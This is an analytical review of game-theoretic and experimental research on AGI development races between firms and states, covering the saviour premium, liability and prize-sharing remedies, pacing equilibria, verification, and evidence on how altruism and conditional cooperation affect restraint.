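So far the states have agreed about how safe each AGI would be. Suppose now that one state puts its own chance of safety at 0.6 and its rival's at 0.5. By leading, it expects to cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1, which is worth 0.1 × 300 = 30. This is the saviour premium, D(π_self − π_rival). With no share for the follower, the pre-emption threshold becomes

(I − D(π_self − π_rival))/π_self = (10 − 30)/0.6 = −33.

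The state will deploy even if the AGI is worthless, because it is giving up 10 to avoid an expected loss of 30. The table shows how the threshold changes with the state's motives and its opinion of its rival. The state's own chance of safety is 0.6 throughout.

| Altruism weight | Cost of catastrophe | Rival's chance of safety, in the state's opinion | Deploys once V exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0.6 | 16.7 |
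| 1/2 | 300 | 0.6 | 16.7 |
| 0 | 300 | 0.5 | −33 |
| 0 | 600 | 0.5 | −83 |
| 1/2 | 300 | 0.5 | −114 |
| 0 | 300 | 0.7 | 67 |
| 0 | 600 | 0.7 | 117 |

In this model, concern about catastrophe strengthens the effect of a state's beliefs about which side is safer. A state that distrusts its rival's safety work hurries more if it fears catastrophe more, and more still if it cares about the rival, because it wants to save the rival from disaster too. In that case, better motives make the race worse. But a state that thinks its rival is more careful waits longer, and fear of catastrophe makes it wait longer still.

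That belief does not have to be strong. With a catastrophe cost of 300, an advantage of 3.3 percentage points is enough to make a state deploy a worthless AGI. With a cost of 3,000, a third of a percentage point is enough, and nobody can measure the safety of an AGI that finely. Two rivals can easily each believe that their own AGI is safer, though at least one must be wrong. Tan attributes this reasoning to the heads of several AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI.

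Even if a state is right that its rival would deploy a less safe AGI, it gives up the safety that more research would bring by hurrying to deploy first. Tan assumes that the chance of safety after τ months of research is 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.1, it takes about 7 months to reach 0.5, 9 months to reach 0.6 and 23 months to reach 0.9. A state that deploys at 0.6 to forestall a rival at 0.5 makes the world a little safer than the rival would have, but if both had waited another 14 months, they could have had an AGI with a 0.9 chance of being safe.

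Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would make the rivals slow down, as many people hope. An accident might raise everyone's estimate of D, but D cancels, and when each rival thinks it is the safer one, a higher D speeds up the race. He thinks an accident would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs.

### The unilateralist's curse

Tan says that his formula for the saviour premium formalises the "unilateralist's curse", but the curse is a different problem. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people or countries who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom can take some action alone. In one of their examples, each of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing aerosols. Nineteen decide that it would do more harm than good, but one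 disagrees and releases them, which lowers the temperature for everybody.

Suppose an action is harmful, and each of N agents independently has probability p of mistakenly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If well-meaning agents each misjudge with probability 0.1, the harmful action happens 41 per cent of the time with five agents and 88 per cent of the time with twenty. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased towards action, because the most optimistic agent decides for the whole group.

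Bostrom and colleagues assume that an action's value does not depend on who takes it, whereas the saviour premium exists only because it does. A would-be saviour may judge correctly that deploying AGI is harmful whoever does it, and deploy anyway because a rival's deployment would be more harmful. Caring more about the harm makes an agent less likely to judge a risky action beneficial, which weakens the curse. If each agent's chance of misjudging fell from 0.1 to 0.05, at least one of five agents would act wrongly 23 per cent of the time. But caring more about the harm also increases the saviour premium.

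To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which agents acting for the common good should be less ready to act alone than their own judgement suggests. They can share their evidence, allow for the chance that they are the most optimistic member of the group, or hold a vote and abide by it. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they had discussed its dangers. The following year, a conference at Asilomar in California produced guidelines for resuming it. But the principle appeals to people who think the other agents are about as sensible as they are. A would-be saviour thinks the rival is less careful, and would want a vote to bind the rival too before accepting the result.

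A vote among those able to act has a further weakness, which Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge. It leaves out people who could have acquired the ability but didn't because they thought the action a bad idea, and this biases the vote towards acting. The problem seems serious for AI, since the companies able to build the most advanced systems were founded by people who thought building them was worth trying.

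The curse and the saviour premium can also occur together. If five companies each have a one in ten chance of badly overrating their own safety work, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one does, and that company may well deploy first.

### Will somebody deploy anyway?

The cancellation effect compares only leading with following, but in the suicide region both states would prefer that neither deploy. The table below adds that option at V = 100, assuming that if both states try to deploy, each is equally likely to be first. In each cell, the state's payoff is on the left and its rival's is on the right.

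| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **State waits** | 0, 0 | −120, −70 |
| **State deploys** | −70, −120 | −95, −95 |

This is an assurance game. A selfish state should wait if it thinks there is more than a 26 per cent chance that its rival will. Above the survival threshold the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, because a state then gains by deploying even if its rival waits. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates where one game turns into the other if deployment costs nothing. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the race is an assurance game whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 10 per cent.

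Better motives help once states have the option to wait. An altruism weight of 1/2 on both sides lowers the trust needed from 26 per cent to 9 per cent. Doubling the loss from catastrophe lowers it to 12 per cent for selfish states. A larger loss even helps when a would-be saviour puts the rival's chance of safety at 0.5, lowering the trust needed from 36 per cent at a loss of 300 to 22 per cent at a loss of 600. Tan's result that concern speeds up the race therefore holds only if a state is nearly certain that its rival will deploy.

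Tan defends that assumption. Abraham and colleagues found that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived downsides of AGI outweigh the advantage of being first, in a model of countries deciding whether to start racing. Tan says his own model applies once a race is under way, when each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a plain-language version of the argument about Washington and Beijing, concludes that "we cannot rely on trust" and must change the game.

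Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think that trust could be enough if states can check on each other. They argue that a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous that both the United States and China would prefer joint restraint, so even checks that are far from perfect could work. Tan partly agrees. He writes that the leader could wait if monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time. But he expects a lagging state to rush out an unsafe AGI when it sees the leader getting close. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, show that even selfish firms will stop at a certain point if each can see at once that the other has stopped. The two camps seem to disagree more about whether rivals can see this than about how bad a catastrophe would be.

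Tan also treats the danger as coming from a single deployment, so that one state's risk replaces the other's. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes instead that every company's research adds to the danger as it proceeds, so a company that slows down removes some risk even if its rivals carry on. In Gan's illustrative calibration, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance to 4 per cent.

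Gan separates two causes of the gap in risk. The companies compete for the prize, and each counts only its own share of the danger. The figures imply that if all three counted the danger to the others as their own, but still competed for the prize, about 60 per cent of the gap would close. Concern about catastrophe does slow this race, though one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all of them.

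### Smaller prizes and unequal rivals

Tan's main results do not require a winner-takes-all race. If the follower gets a quarter of the prize, the thresholds in the example become 33 and 289, so the suicide region is still wide. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, derives the exact condition for the region to exist, D > IS/((1 − 2S)(1 − π)). With a quarter share, the region exists whenever the loss from catastrophe exceeds 12.5.

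The region would disappear if the loser could expect nearly half of the prize. That is more plausible if AGI arrives gradually. Katzke and Futerman argue that the first state to develop superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage only if the technology produced a very rapid leap in capability and could undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. With gradual progress, rivals could keep up. Katzke and Futerman add that if a decisive advantage seemed likely, rivals might attack the leader's data centres before it finished, which is another reason not to race.

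Differences in capability matter more than differences in how much each state would suffer. Tan assumes that D is the same for both states, but this matters little, because each state's D appears in its own payoff whether it leads or follows, and so cancels. Roussel and colleagues' formulas cover a case with moderate uncertainty about who will win, where the loser gets nothing and the frontrunner's lead is twice the speed a state gains by racing. In that case, the frontrunner will pause, even against a racing rival, if a catastrophe would be at least 0.15 times as bad as a safe win would be good. The laggard will join a pause only if it would be at least 1.9 times as bad. Between these figures, making the frontrunner's leaders more worried about catastrophe changes nothing, because they are already willing to pause. A joint pause would require the laggard's leaders to change their minds.

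### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan's remedies change the payoffs. He would make the leader alone liable for an unsafe deployment, so that the catastrophe no longer cancels out when a state compares leading with following. If the liability is P and the follower receives none of it, the pre-emption threshold becomes (I + (1 − π)P)/π. In the example, a liability of 100 raises it from 16.7 to 83, and a liability of 600, twice the cost of a catastrophe to each state, to the planner's threshold of 416.7.

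No court could collect after human extinction, so Tan wants the leader to deposit the money beforehand, in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond (a bond whose proceeds are forfeited if a defined event occurs). The leader would lose it by deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. His formula does not quite fit this design, because in the formula the leader pays only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe. If deploying without a certificate always forfeits the money, 240 is enough to reach the planner's threshold, instead of 600.

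Tan concedes that no company or state could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, though smaller sums would still help. Insurance can cover only part of the gap. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) estimates that insurers could feasibly cover about 20 billion dollars in damages and calls existential risks uninsurable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports a proposal by Weil to charge punitive damages after near misses, so that companies pay for risking a catastrophe before one happens. It also discusses making the rest of the industry pay what a bankrupt company cannot. That would compensate victims, but in Tan's model it would weaken the deterrent, because any cost that leader and follower share equally again cancels out.

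Tan's other remedy is to raise the follower's share. He calls this a windfall clause, although the money would go to the rival and not to good causes. In the example, the suicide region disappears when the follower gets 48 per cent.

Prize-sharing deters states that want the prize but does little to deter a would-be saviour. With an equal split and V = 100, a state that puts its own chance of safety at 0.6 and its rival's at 0.5 still does better by 25 if it leads. Liability does affect such a state, since a liability of 300 raises its threshold from −33 to 167.

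Kapelko objects that both remedies need an authority that can coerce the players, and that no such authority exists worldwide. He proposes a voluntary broker that would arrange for companies to share computing power and data, charge them a fee, and spend it on safety research. Companies would join to benefit from the sharing. But sharing also speeds them up, and Kapelko shows that the scheme can fail if too much of the research it funds improves capabilities as well as safety.

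## A model in which self-interested firms slow down

Tan's remedies need an authority to enforce them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. They wrote the paper in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slower pace. Because these firms have no good motives, the model is a useful check on how much restraint depends on such motives.

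### Speed, safety and profit

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, so a year at full speed adds 1. Safety research and institutions raise the *safety threshold*, the highest capability that is safe at a given time, at a fixed speed g that is slower than full speed.

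There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms run a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The risk depends only on the more capable firm, and it lasts until the threshold catches up, even if that firm pauses.

A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance. Development costs nothing, so the only reason to slow down is the danger.

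Under the *racing* strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the *pacing* strategy, a firm's speed depends on both firms' positions. If the firms are level, they race up to the threshold and then advance with it. If they are level but a little above the threshold, they pause until it catches up. If one firm is behind, it goes at full speed until it draws level, while the leader either waits or races on, whichever gives the leader the higher payoff.

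### Three levels of risk

Suppose that α is 0.4 and β is 0.2, that safety advances at half of full speed, and that firms discount future profit at a rate of 0.3 a year. Suppose also that the yearly risk of disaster, λ, is the same no matter how far the leading firm is above the threshold. A λ of 0.10 means a little under a 10 per cent chance of disaster each year.

If both firms race, their profits grow at 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 a year, and the risk of disaster, λ, reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would. Measured in years of current profit, each firm is worth 1/(0.3 + λ − 0.2). If both keep to the threshold, their profits grow at only 0.1 a year, but they run no risk, and each is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5. Pacing together is therefore worth as much to each firm as racing together when λ is 0.10, and more when λ is higher.

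| Yearly risk above the threshold | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | Strategies in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5 | racing only |
| 0.15 | 4 | 5 | racing or pacing |
| 0.25 | 2.9 | 5 | pacing only |

In general, the lower boundary is (1 − g)(α − β). Below it, both firms do better by racing even after accounting for the possible disaster, so no promise or threat could make them pace permanently. Selfishness does the most harm in this region, because a yearly risk of 0.08 could be terrible for everyone else.

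The upper boundary is (1 − g)α, or 0.20 in the example. It comes from the case of a firm that reaches the threshold with a small lead over a rival who will race whatever happens. For each year that the leader keeps to the threshold's pace, it gives up half a year of progress and so loses profit at a rate of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, but it avoids a risk of λ. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if λ is above 0.20. When both firms slow down, the loss is only 0.10, because each gains from the other's slower progress. If λ is between 0.10 and 0.20, slowing down is worthwhile for a firm only if its rival slows down too.

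In that middle region, a race can continue even when slowing down would leave the leader only slightly worse off. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, with different numbers, in which the race would resume if the leader kept to the threshold until its rival caught up. The leader would end up 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced from the start, so it races.

Firms also have to start pacing early enough. With a yearly risk of 0.15, firms that are tied and already above the threshold will pause only if the threshold would catch up with them within about a year, and otherwise they race. A leader on the threshold will wait for its rival only if it is ahead by less than about a year and a half of full-speed work.

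Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because pacing firms give up less growth. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed instead of half, the two boundaries would fall to 0.05 and 0.10. Fudenberg and Koh show that patience also helps when the risk rises with distance above the threshold, because patient firms care more about the greater danger later in the race.

However, cooperation between selfish firms can endanger the public. Some equilibria in the middle region give both firms more than pacing does. If profits grow fast enough, the firms can take turns at risky development, each tolerating the other's turn because it expects one of its own.

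### Adding concern for others

Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm loses only its profits in a disaster. They add in a footnote that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted any of society's losses. They do not work this out, but it is easy to do in the constant-risk example.

Suppose that a firm minds the harm to outsiders as much as losing five years of profit, at the level racing firms would be earning when disaster struck. That roughly doubles what it has at stake, since a pacing firm is itself worth five years of profit. The value of joint racing falls to (1 − 5λ)/(0.1 + λ), and joint pacing is still worth 5. The two are equal at λ = 0.05, half the earlier figure. (If the harm stayed fixed at five years of the firm's starting profit, the figure would be about 0.07.)

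The upper boundary falls as well, if the harm grows over time at the same rate as racing firms' profits, whatever one firm does.

| Harm to outsiders, in years of profit | Pacing possible above | Racing no longer an equilibrium above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 45 | 0.01 | 0.036 |

Concern for outsiders has a large effect in this model. At a yearly risk of 0.15, selfish firms might either race or pace, while firms with the level of concern in the second row would pace. At 0.08, selfish firms would race, while the concerned firms could pace.

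But every row still has a middle region where the firms' motives don't determine which equilibrium they reach. The firms in the last row, which face a yearly risk of 0.03, value joint pacing at 5 and joint racing at −2.7, so they would prefer no industry at all to joint racing. Racing is still an equilibrium because of the cancellation effect, in which a level firm that slows down alone does not change the danger to the public.

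Concern for the rival, by contrast, leaves the lower boundary at 0.10, because level firms earn the same as each other whether both race or both pace. But a leader who cares about its rival has an extra reason to wait for it. If both firms have an altruism weight of 1/4, the upper boundary falls from 0.20 to 0.14. At a weight of 1/2 it falls to 0.10, so the middle region disappears, and the firms always pace when pacing is better for both of them. At a risk of 0.08, however, they would still race, so their concern for each other would not help the public.

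### Seeing what the rival is doing

The model so far assumes that each firm sees the other's capability immediately, but AI companies often have more capable models internally than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh study a version in which a firm's progress becomes visible, and begins to bring profit and risk, only after a fixed lag. If one firm secretly speeds up while the other keeps to the threshold, it can build a lead for the length of the lag. The rival can race once it finds out, but it can never close the gap, because neither firm can go faster than full speed.

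With the example's numbers, selfish firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to about six months at a yearly risk of 0.11, thirteen months at 0.12 and three years at 0.15. Below 0.10 they can't sustain it at any lag, and above 0.20 they can sustain it at every lag. Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag and level of risk, though in a weaker sense that doesn't require a firm's plans to be sensible in situations that never arise.

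Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, follow their internal research and report on it before deployment. Firms that cared about outsiders could also tolerate a longer lag. At a yearly risk of 0.12, they could tolerate about 15 years instead of 13 months if they minded the harm to outsiders as much as losing five years of profit. Better motives and better monitoring can therefore partly substitute for each other, although a firm would still have to know that its rival had those motives.

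Gan considers full openness, where every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research moves every lab forward, so each bears all the extra danger it causes. Gan finds that selfish labs would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Real releases differ from this case because labs publish late, keep some research private, and have foreign rivals who can read what they publish.

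Visibility may not be enough if a firm doubts that its rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh take this up in *Racing to Ruin*, their paper from July 2026, where a firm that stops can never restart and news of its stopping takes a while to arrive. Each firm thinks there is some chance that the other is a "crazy type" who never stops. In their example the technology is so dangerous that a race ends in disaster after about a year on average. If news takes two years on average, their formulas give three outcomes:

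- If each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9 per cent, both race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- Between 9 and 17 per cent, stopping at once and racing for ever are both equilibria.
- Above 17 per cent, it can pay to stop first. At 50 per cent, two rational firms race for ever with a probability of at most 4 per cent.

These thresholds are low because the danger is extreme. The belief a firm needs is also modest, since a rational rival in this model is purely selfish and would stop on learning that the other firm had stopped.

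Learning sooner whether a rival has stopped can discourage firms from stopping, unless the delay becomes short enough. If each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational, both can stop at once when the news takes more than about two years and four months to arrive on average. If the average delay is between about seven months and two years and four months, each firm does better by racing until it sees that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Below about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

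### Restraint between states

Abraham and colleagues reach a similar result for two countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated path to AGI. The first to get there receives A and the second receives B. If only one country accelerates, the other has a probability x of being first, where x is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger.

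A firm that accelerates against a cautious rival therefore has an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and bears a cost of c. With A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, the gain is 12. If c is below 12, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is above 12, it is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same two equilibria as an assurance game.

Altruism makes restraint easier. If each country has an altruism weight of 1/2, the figure of 12 falls to 4. When the cost c is 24, a selfish country will be cautious only if it thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that the other will be, while an altruistic country needs only a 17 per cent chance. But a country that is certain its rival will accelerate will accelerate too at any weight below 1, because both will incur c anyway. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasise verification, which lets a country show that it is keeping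 to the baseline path.

In Roussel and colleagues' model of two states deciding whether to pause, self-interest can also favor a pause under some conditions. The philosophers restate the argument for general readers in *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven. They point out that a nuclear warhead mainly harms its target, whereas a superintelligence out of control would threaten the country that built it as much as its rival. If that danger looks bad enough, they argue, a state will want a moratorium "not because states have become altruistic" but because the expected value of racing has turned negative. They think moral appeals have never made much difference to strategy.

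Their conclusion is stronger than their model supports. For the equally matched states described earlier, with the loser getting nothing, Roussel and colleagues' formula makes the expected value of a race negative once a catastrophe would be about 2.8 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Racing remains an equilibrium until that ratio reaches 8.9. Between the two ratios, each state expects the race to leave it worse off but still does better to race if the other does. The essay acknowledges that a lack of trust and verification might prevent a moratorium even when both states would gain from it.

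Altruism still matters to the argument, because the cost of catastrophe in the model is whatever a government takes it to be, and a government that counted the deaths of foreigners and the loss of future generations would put it higher. The essay relies on this perceived cost rising, and cites statements by researchers, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as evidence. It also acknowledges that current investment suggests the major powers still expect to gain more from racing than they stand to lose.

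### Why a single deployment gives a different answer

In Tan's model, fear of catastrophe doesn't slow the race, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a high enough risk makes selfish firms slow down. Tan's states compare only being first with being second, and both outcomes include the catastrophe. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that matches its rival's speed chooses between racing together and slowing down together, and only racing brings disaster.

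The second comparison makes sense only if a rival can respond to a breakaway before it has gone far. Fudenberg and Koh show that permanent pacing is possible exactly when each firm values it at least as much as joint racing. The firms sustain it with a *grim trigger*, in which both pace until one breaks away and then both race forever. A firm that breaks away is therefore choosing joint racing.

In Abraham and colleagues' repeated version, caution is easier to sustain when countries have time to respond to each other. The countries choose again in each round, and there is some chance that AGI arrives and ends the game. Suppose the returns from ordinary AI progress are the same on either path, and both countries accelerate for good if either one does. With the earlier numbers, caution then holds if c exceeds 12 times the chance that AGI arrives in the current round. If AGI is certain to arrive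 in that round, c must be above 12, as in the one-shot game. If the chance is one in ten, c only has to be above 1.2, even though the countries' motives are the same.

The lack of a response is also why Gan thinks a voluntary pledge would fail. Each lab in Gan's model chooses one level of research for the whole period, so a lab that broke the pledge would gain without the others responding.

For self-interested firms to slow down, restraint must also reduce the danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a pause eventually makes the firms safe because the threshold catches up. Fudenberg and Koh end *Racing to Ruin* by considering the case where existing systems remain dangerous after everybody stops. A uniformly higher level of danger then makes the race longer, because firms that may not survive anyway have less future profit to protect. A danger that builds up as the race goes on gives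 firms more reason to stop. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests that adding cumulative risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

Finally, pacing works in Fudenberg and Koh's model because no lead is ever decisive. In the example, a lead of one year's full-speed work raises the leader's profit by about half and cuts the follower's by less than a fifth, so the follower can always retaliate. If one more step would put the leader beyond reach, the follower could no longer credibly threaten to race afterwards. Abraham and colleagues note the standard result that selfish players in a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds defect in the last round, since nobody can punish them afterwards, and so defect in every earlier round too. Firms that agreed about when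 the decisive step would come could likewise stop holding back long before they reached it.

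## An experiment in which people played an AI race

The firms and states in these models choose their best reply to each other. People may be more careful or more reckless. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and 340 finished the task. About 44 per cent came from South Africa, and the average age was 28.

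### The race

Each participant ran a company racing another participant's company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round.

The company with the most steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and companies that tied split the prize. In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6.

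Only a winner could suffer a "setback", which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

For players who make the same choice in every round, the formulas in the paper give these average earnings in points:

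| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Always Safe against always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10 per cent there is no dilemma, because two reckless players earn slightly more than two careful ones. At 60 and 90 per cent, the payoffs in the table form an assurance game.

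Players could change their choice from round to round. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a player could choose Unsafe once and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, choosing Unsafe once carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback and earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe. The temptation to race was strong at every level of risk.

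### What people did

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses. They expected that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and that attitudes to risk would affect how people played. Neither hypothesis held. People played almost identically at 60 and 90 per cent. To measure attitudes to risk, they asked each participant before the race to pick one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. Participants who picked bolder gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

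The 10 per cent group did choose Unsafe more often than the others, by a margin that chance would rarely produce. But Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing the early results, and it differed in other ways. About 69 per cent of the people in it were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group.

These results fit poorly with a simple version of the structural explanation. Raising the maximum risk from 10 to 90 per cent cuts the earnings of two reckless players from 61 points to 7, yet Unsafe play fell by only 8 percentage points. Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population whose members tend to copy the strategies that earn most. When the simulated players respond strongly to earnings, they choose Unsafe nearly all the time when the maximum risk is 60 per cent and hardly ever when it is 90. Real participants responded much less to the incentives.

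After the preregistered tests failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. They call this analysis exploratory. Such a search is more likely to turn up a coincidence than a test chosen in advance.

The strongest pattern was that people tended to do what their rival had just done. Among players who had just chosen Safe themselves, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe (a log-odds coefficient of 0.61). If such a player had a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move by the rival, the chance would be 65 per cent after an Unsafe one. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, it would rise from 50 to about 73 per cent.

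The evidence about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step further behind raised a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57 per cent. If position made no difference, a result this strong would occur by chance slightly less than one time in twenty. The result is no longer statistically significant when the regression leaves out each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern was reversed, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose it again. The effect of position is hard to isolate partly because choosing Unsafe puts players ahead, so the leaders include many people who were inclined to race anyway.

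Even the tendency to copy may be smaller than it looks. Some pairs may have been reckless from the start, so their choices would look alike even if neither player was reacting to the other. The type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered allows for this by giving each group its own baseline. It roughly halves the coefficient for the rival's move, to 0.28, which is just short of statistical significance. They warn that none of these coefficients isolates the effect of one move on the next.

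Players also seemed to differ in lasting ways. Those who chose Unsafe in the first round, before seeing the rival do anything, had about a third higher odds of choosing it later than other players. The gamble task did not capture whatever made them start that way.

### What the experiment did not test

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that competitive pressure matters more than attitudes to risk, and that policy should reduce that pressure. They may be right, but the experiment cannot show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition, because every participant faced a rival and the same prize, and only the maximum risk varied. No group developed the technology alone or competed for a smaller prize. The experiment also cannot show whether players who copied an Unsafe move feared losing or wanted to retaliate.

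More importantly for the motivational explanation, Fernández Domingos and Han did not measure how much participants cared about other people. The gamble task measured their taste for gambling, which is different from a lack of altruism, so its failure to predict how they played is little evidence about whether kinder people would race less.

Concern for the rival could have made a difference. Suppose the maximum risk is 60 per cent and both players choose once for the whole race. A selfish player should choose Safe only if there is more than a 68 per cent chance that the rival will, but for a player with an altruism weight of 1/2 the threshold is only 23 per cent. It takes more altruism to remove the temptation to take the prize with a single Unsafe move. In the nine-round example above, a player would need an altruism weight of about 0.8 to leave a trusting rival half of the prize.

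Concern for outsiders, by contrast, gave participants no reason to choose Safe, because a setback cost the winner a few pounds and harmed nobody else. Fernández Domingos and Han list this among the limitations of their study, and note that many real safety failures harm other people or society at large.

### Do kinder people cooperate more?

Other experiments do measure concern for others, though in simpler games. Many use *social value orientation*, psychologists' measure of a person's altruism weight. In one common test, people can choose 500 points each, 560 for themselves and 300 for a stranger, or 490 for themselves and 90 for the stranger. People who usually choose the equal split count as prosocial, and those who usually take the 560 points count as individualists. Those who usually choose 490 and 90 count as competitors, because they give up points to finish further ahead. The equal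 split is the best choice for anyone whose weight is above 0.3, while competitors behave as if their weight were negative.

Prosocial people cooperate more. Balliet, Parks and Joireman (2009), in *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined the results of earlier studies and found a correlation of 0.30 between social value orientation and cooperation. If half of the players were prosocial and half of all choices were cooperative, a correlation of 0.30 would mean that 65 per cent of the prosocial players cooperated and 35 per cent of the others. The correlation was 0.23 in studies that paid participants and 0.39 in studies that did not. Character seems to matter less when money is at stake, and an AI race has far more at stake than any laboratory game.

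No other trait does much better. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) analysed 770 studies of 51 personality traits in six kinds of economic game, and none of the traits had an average correlation with prosocial behaviour above 0.26. Behaviour within a single game is fairly stable. In research the paper cites, people who played the same game twice behaved similarly both times, with correlations of 0.7 to 0.8, but the correlation between one game and another was only about 0.4. Someone looking for cooperative leaders would therefore learn more from watching how people behave in a situation like the race than from a personality test.

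Incentives can also make up for a lack of concern for others. According to *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a 2025 review, individualists and competitors cooperate about as much as prosocial people when cooperating brings economic rewards.

Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues (2018), in *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, found that prosocial people expect more cooperation from others, which partly explains why they cooperate more themselves. Individualists and competitors also cooperate more when they expect their partner to. A purely selfish player would defect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma whatever they expected, so many people who look selfish in the tests seem to treat the dilemma more like an assurance game. People might claim to have expected cooperation only to justify their own choice, but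 Pletzer and colleagues cite an analysis of 104 studies in which the link was equally strong whether researchers asked about expectations before or after the choice.

### Conditional cooperators

People who cooperate as long as others do are called conditional cooperators. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, counted them in an experiment with 44 students in Zurich. Students in groups of four each received 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Each token in the project paid every member 0.4, so contributing a token cost the contributor 0.6 and gave the other three 1.2 between them. The groups played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

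Each student filled in a table with how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three. Half of the students (22) were conditional cooperators, who gave more if the others gave more. Another 13 gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. Six matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more, and the remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

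The altruism weight describes these students' behaviour badly. Somebody who valued the others' gains more than half as much as their own would put in all 20 tokens whatever the others did, and nobody in the experiment did that. The conditional cooperators cared about the others' payoffs only if the others were doing their share. Most also gave a little less than the rest of the group, which Fischbacher and colleagues call a "self-serving bias".

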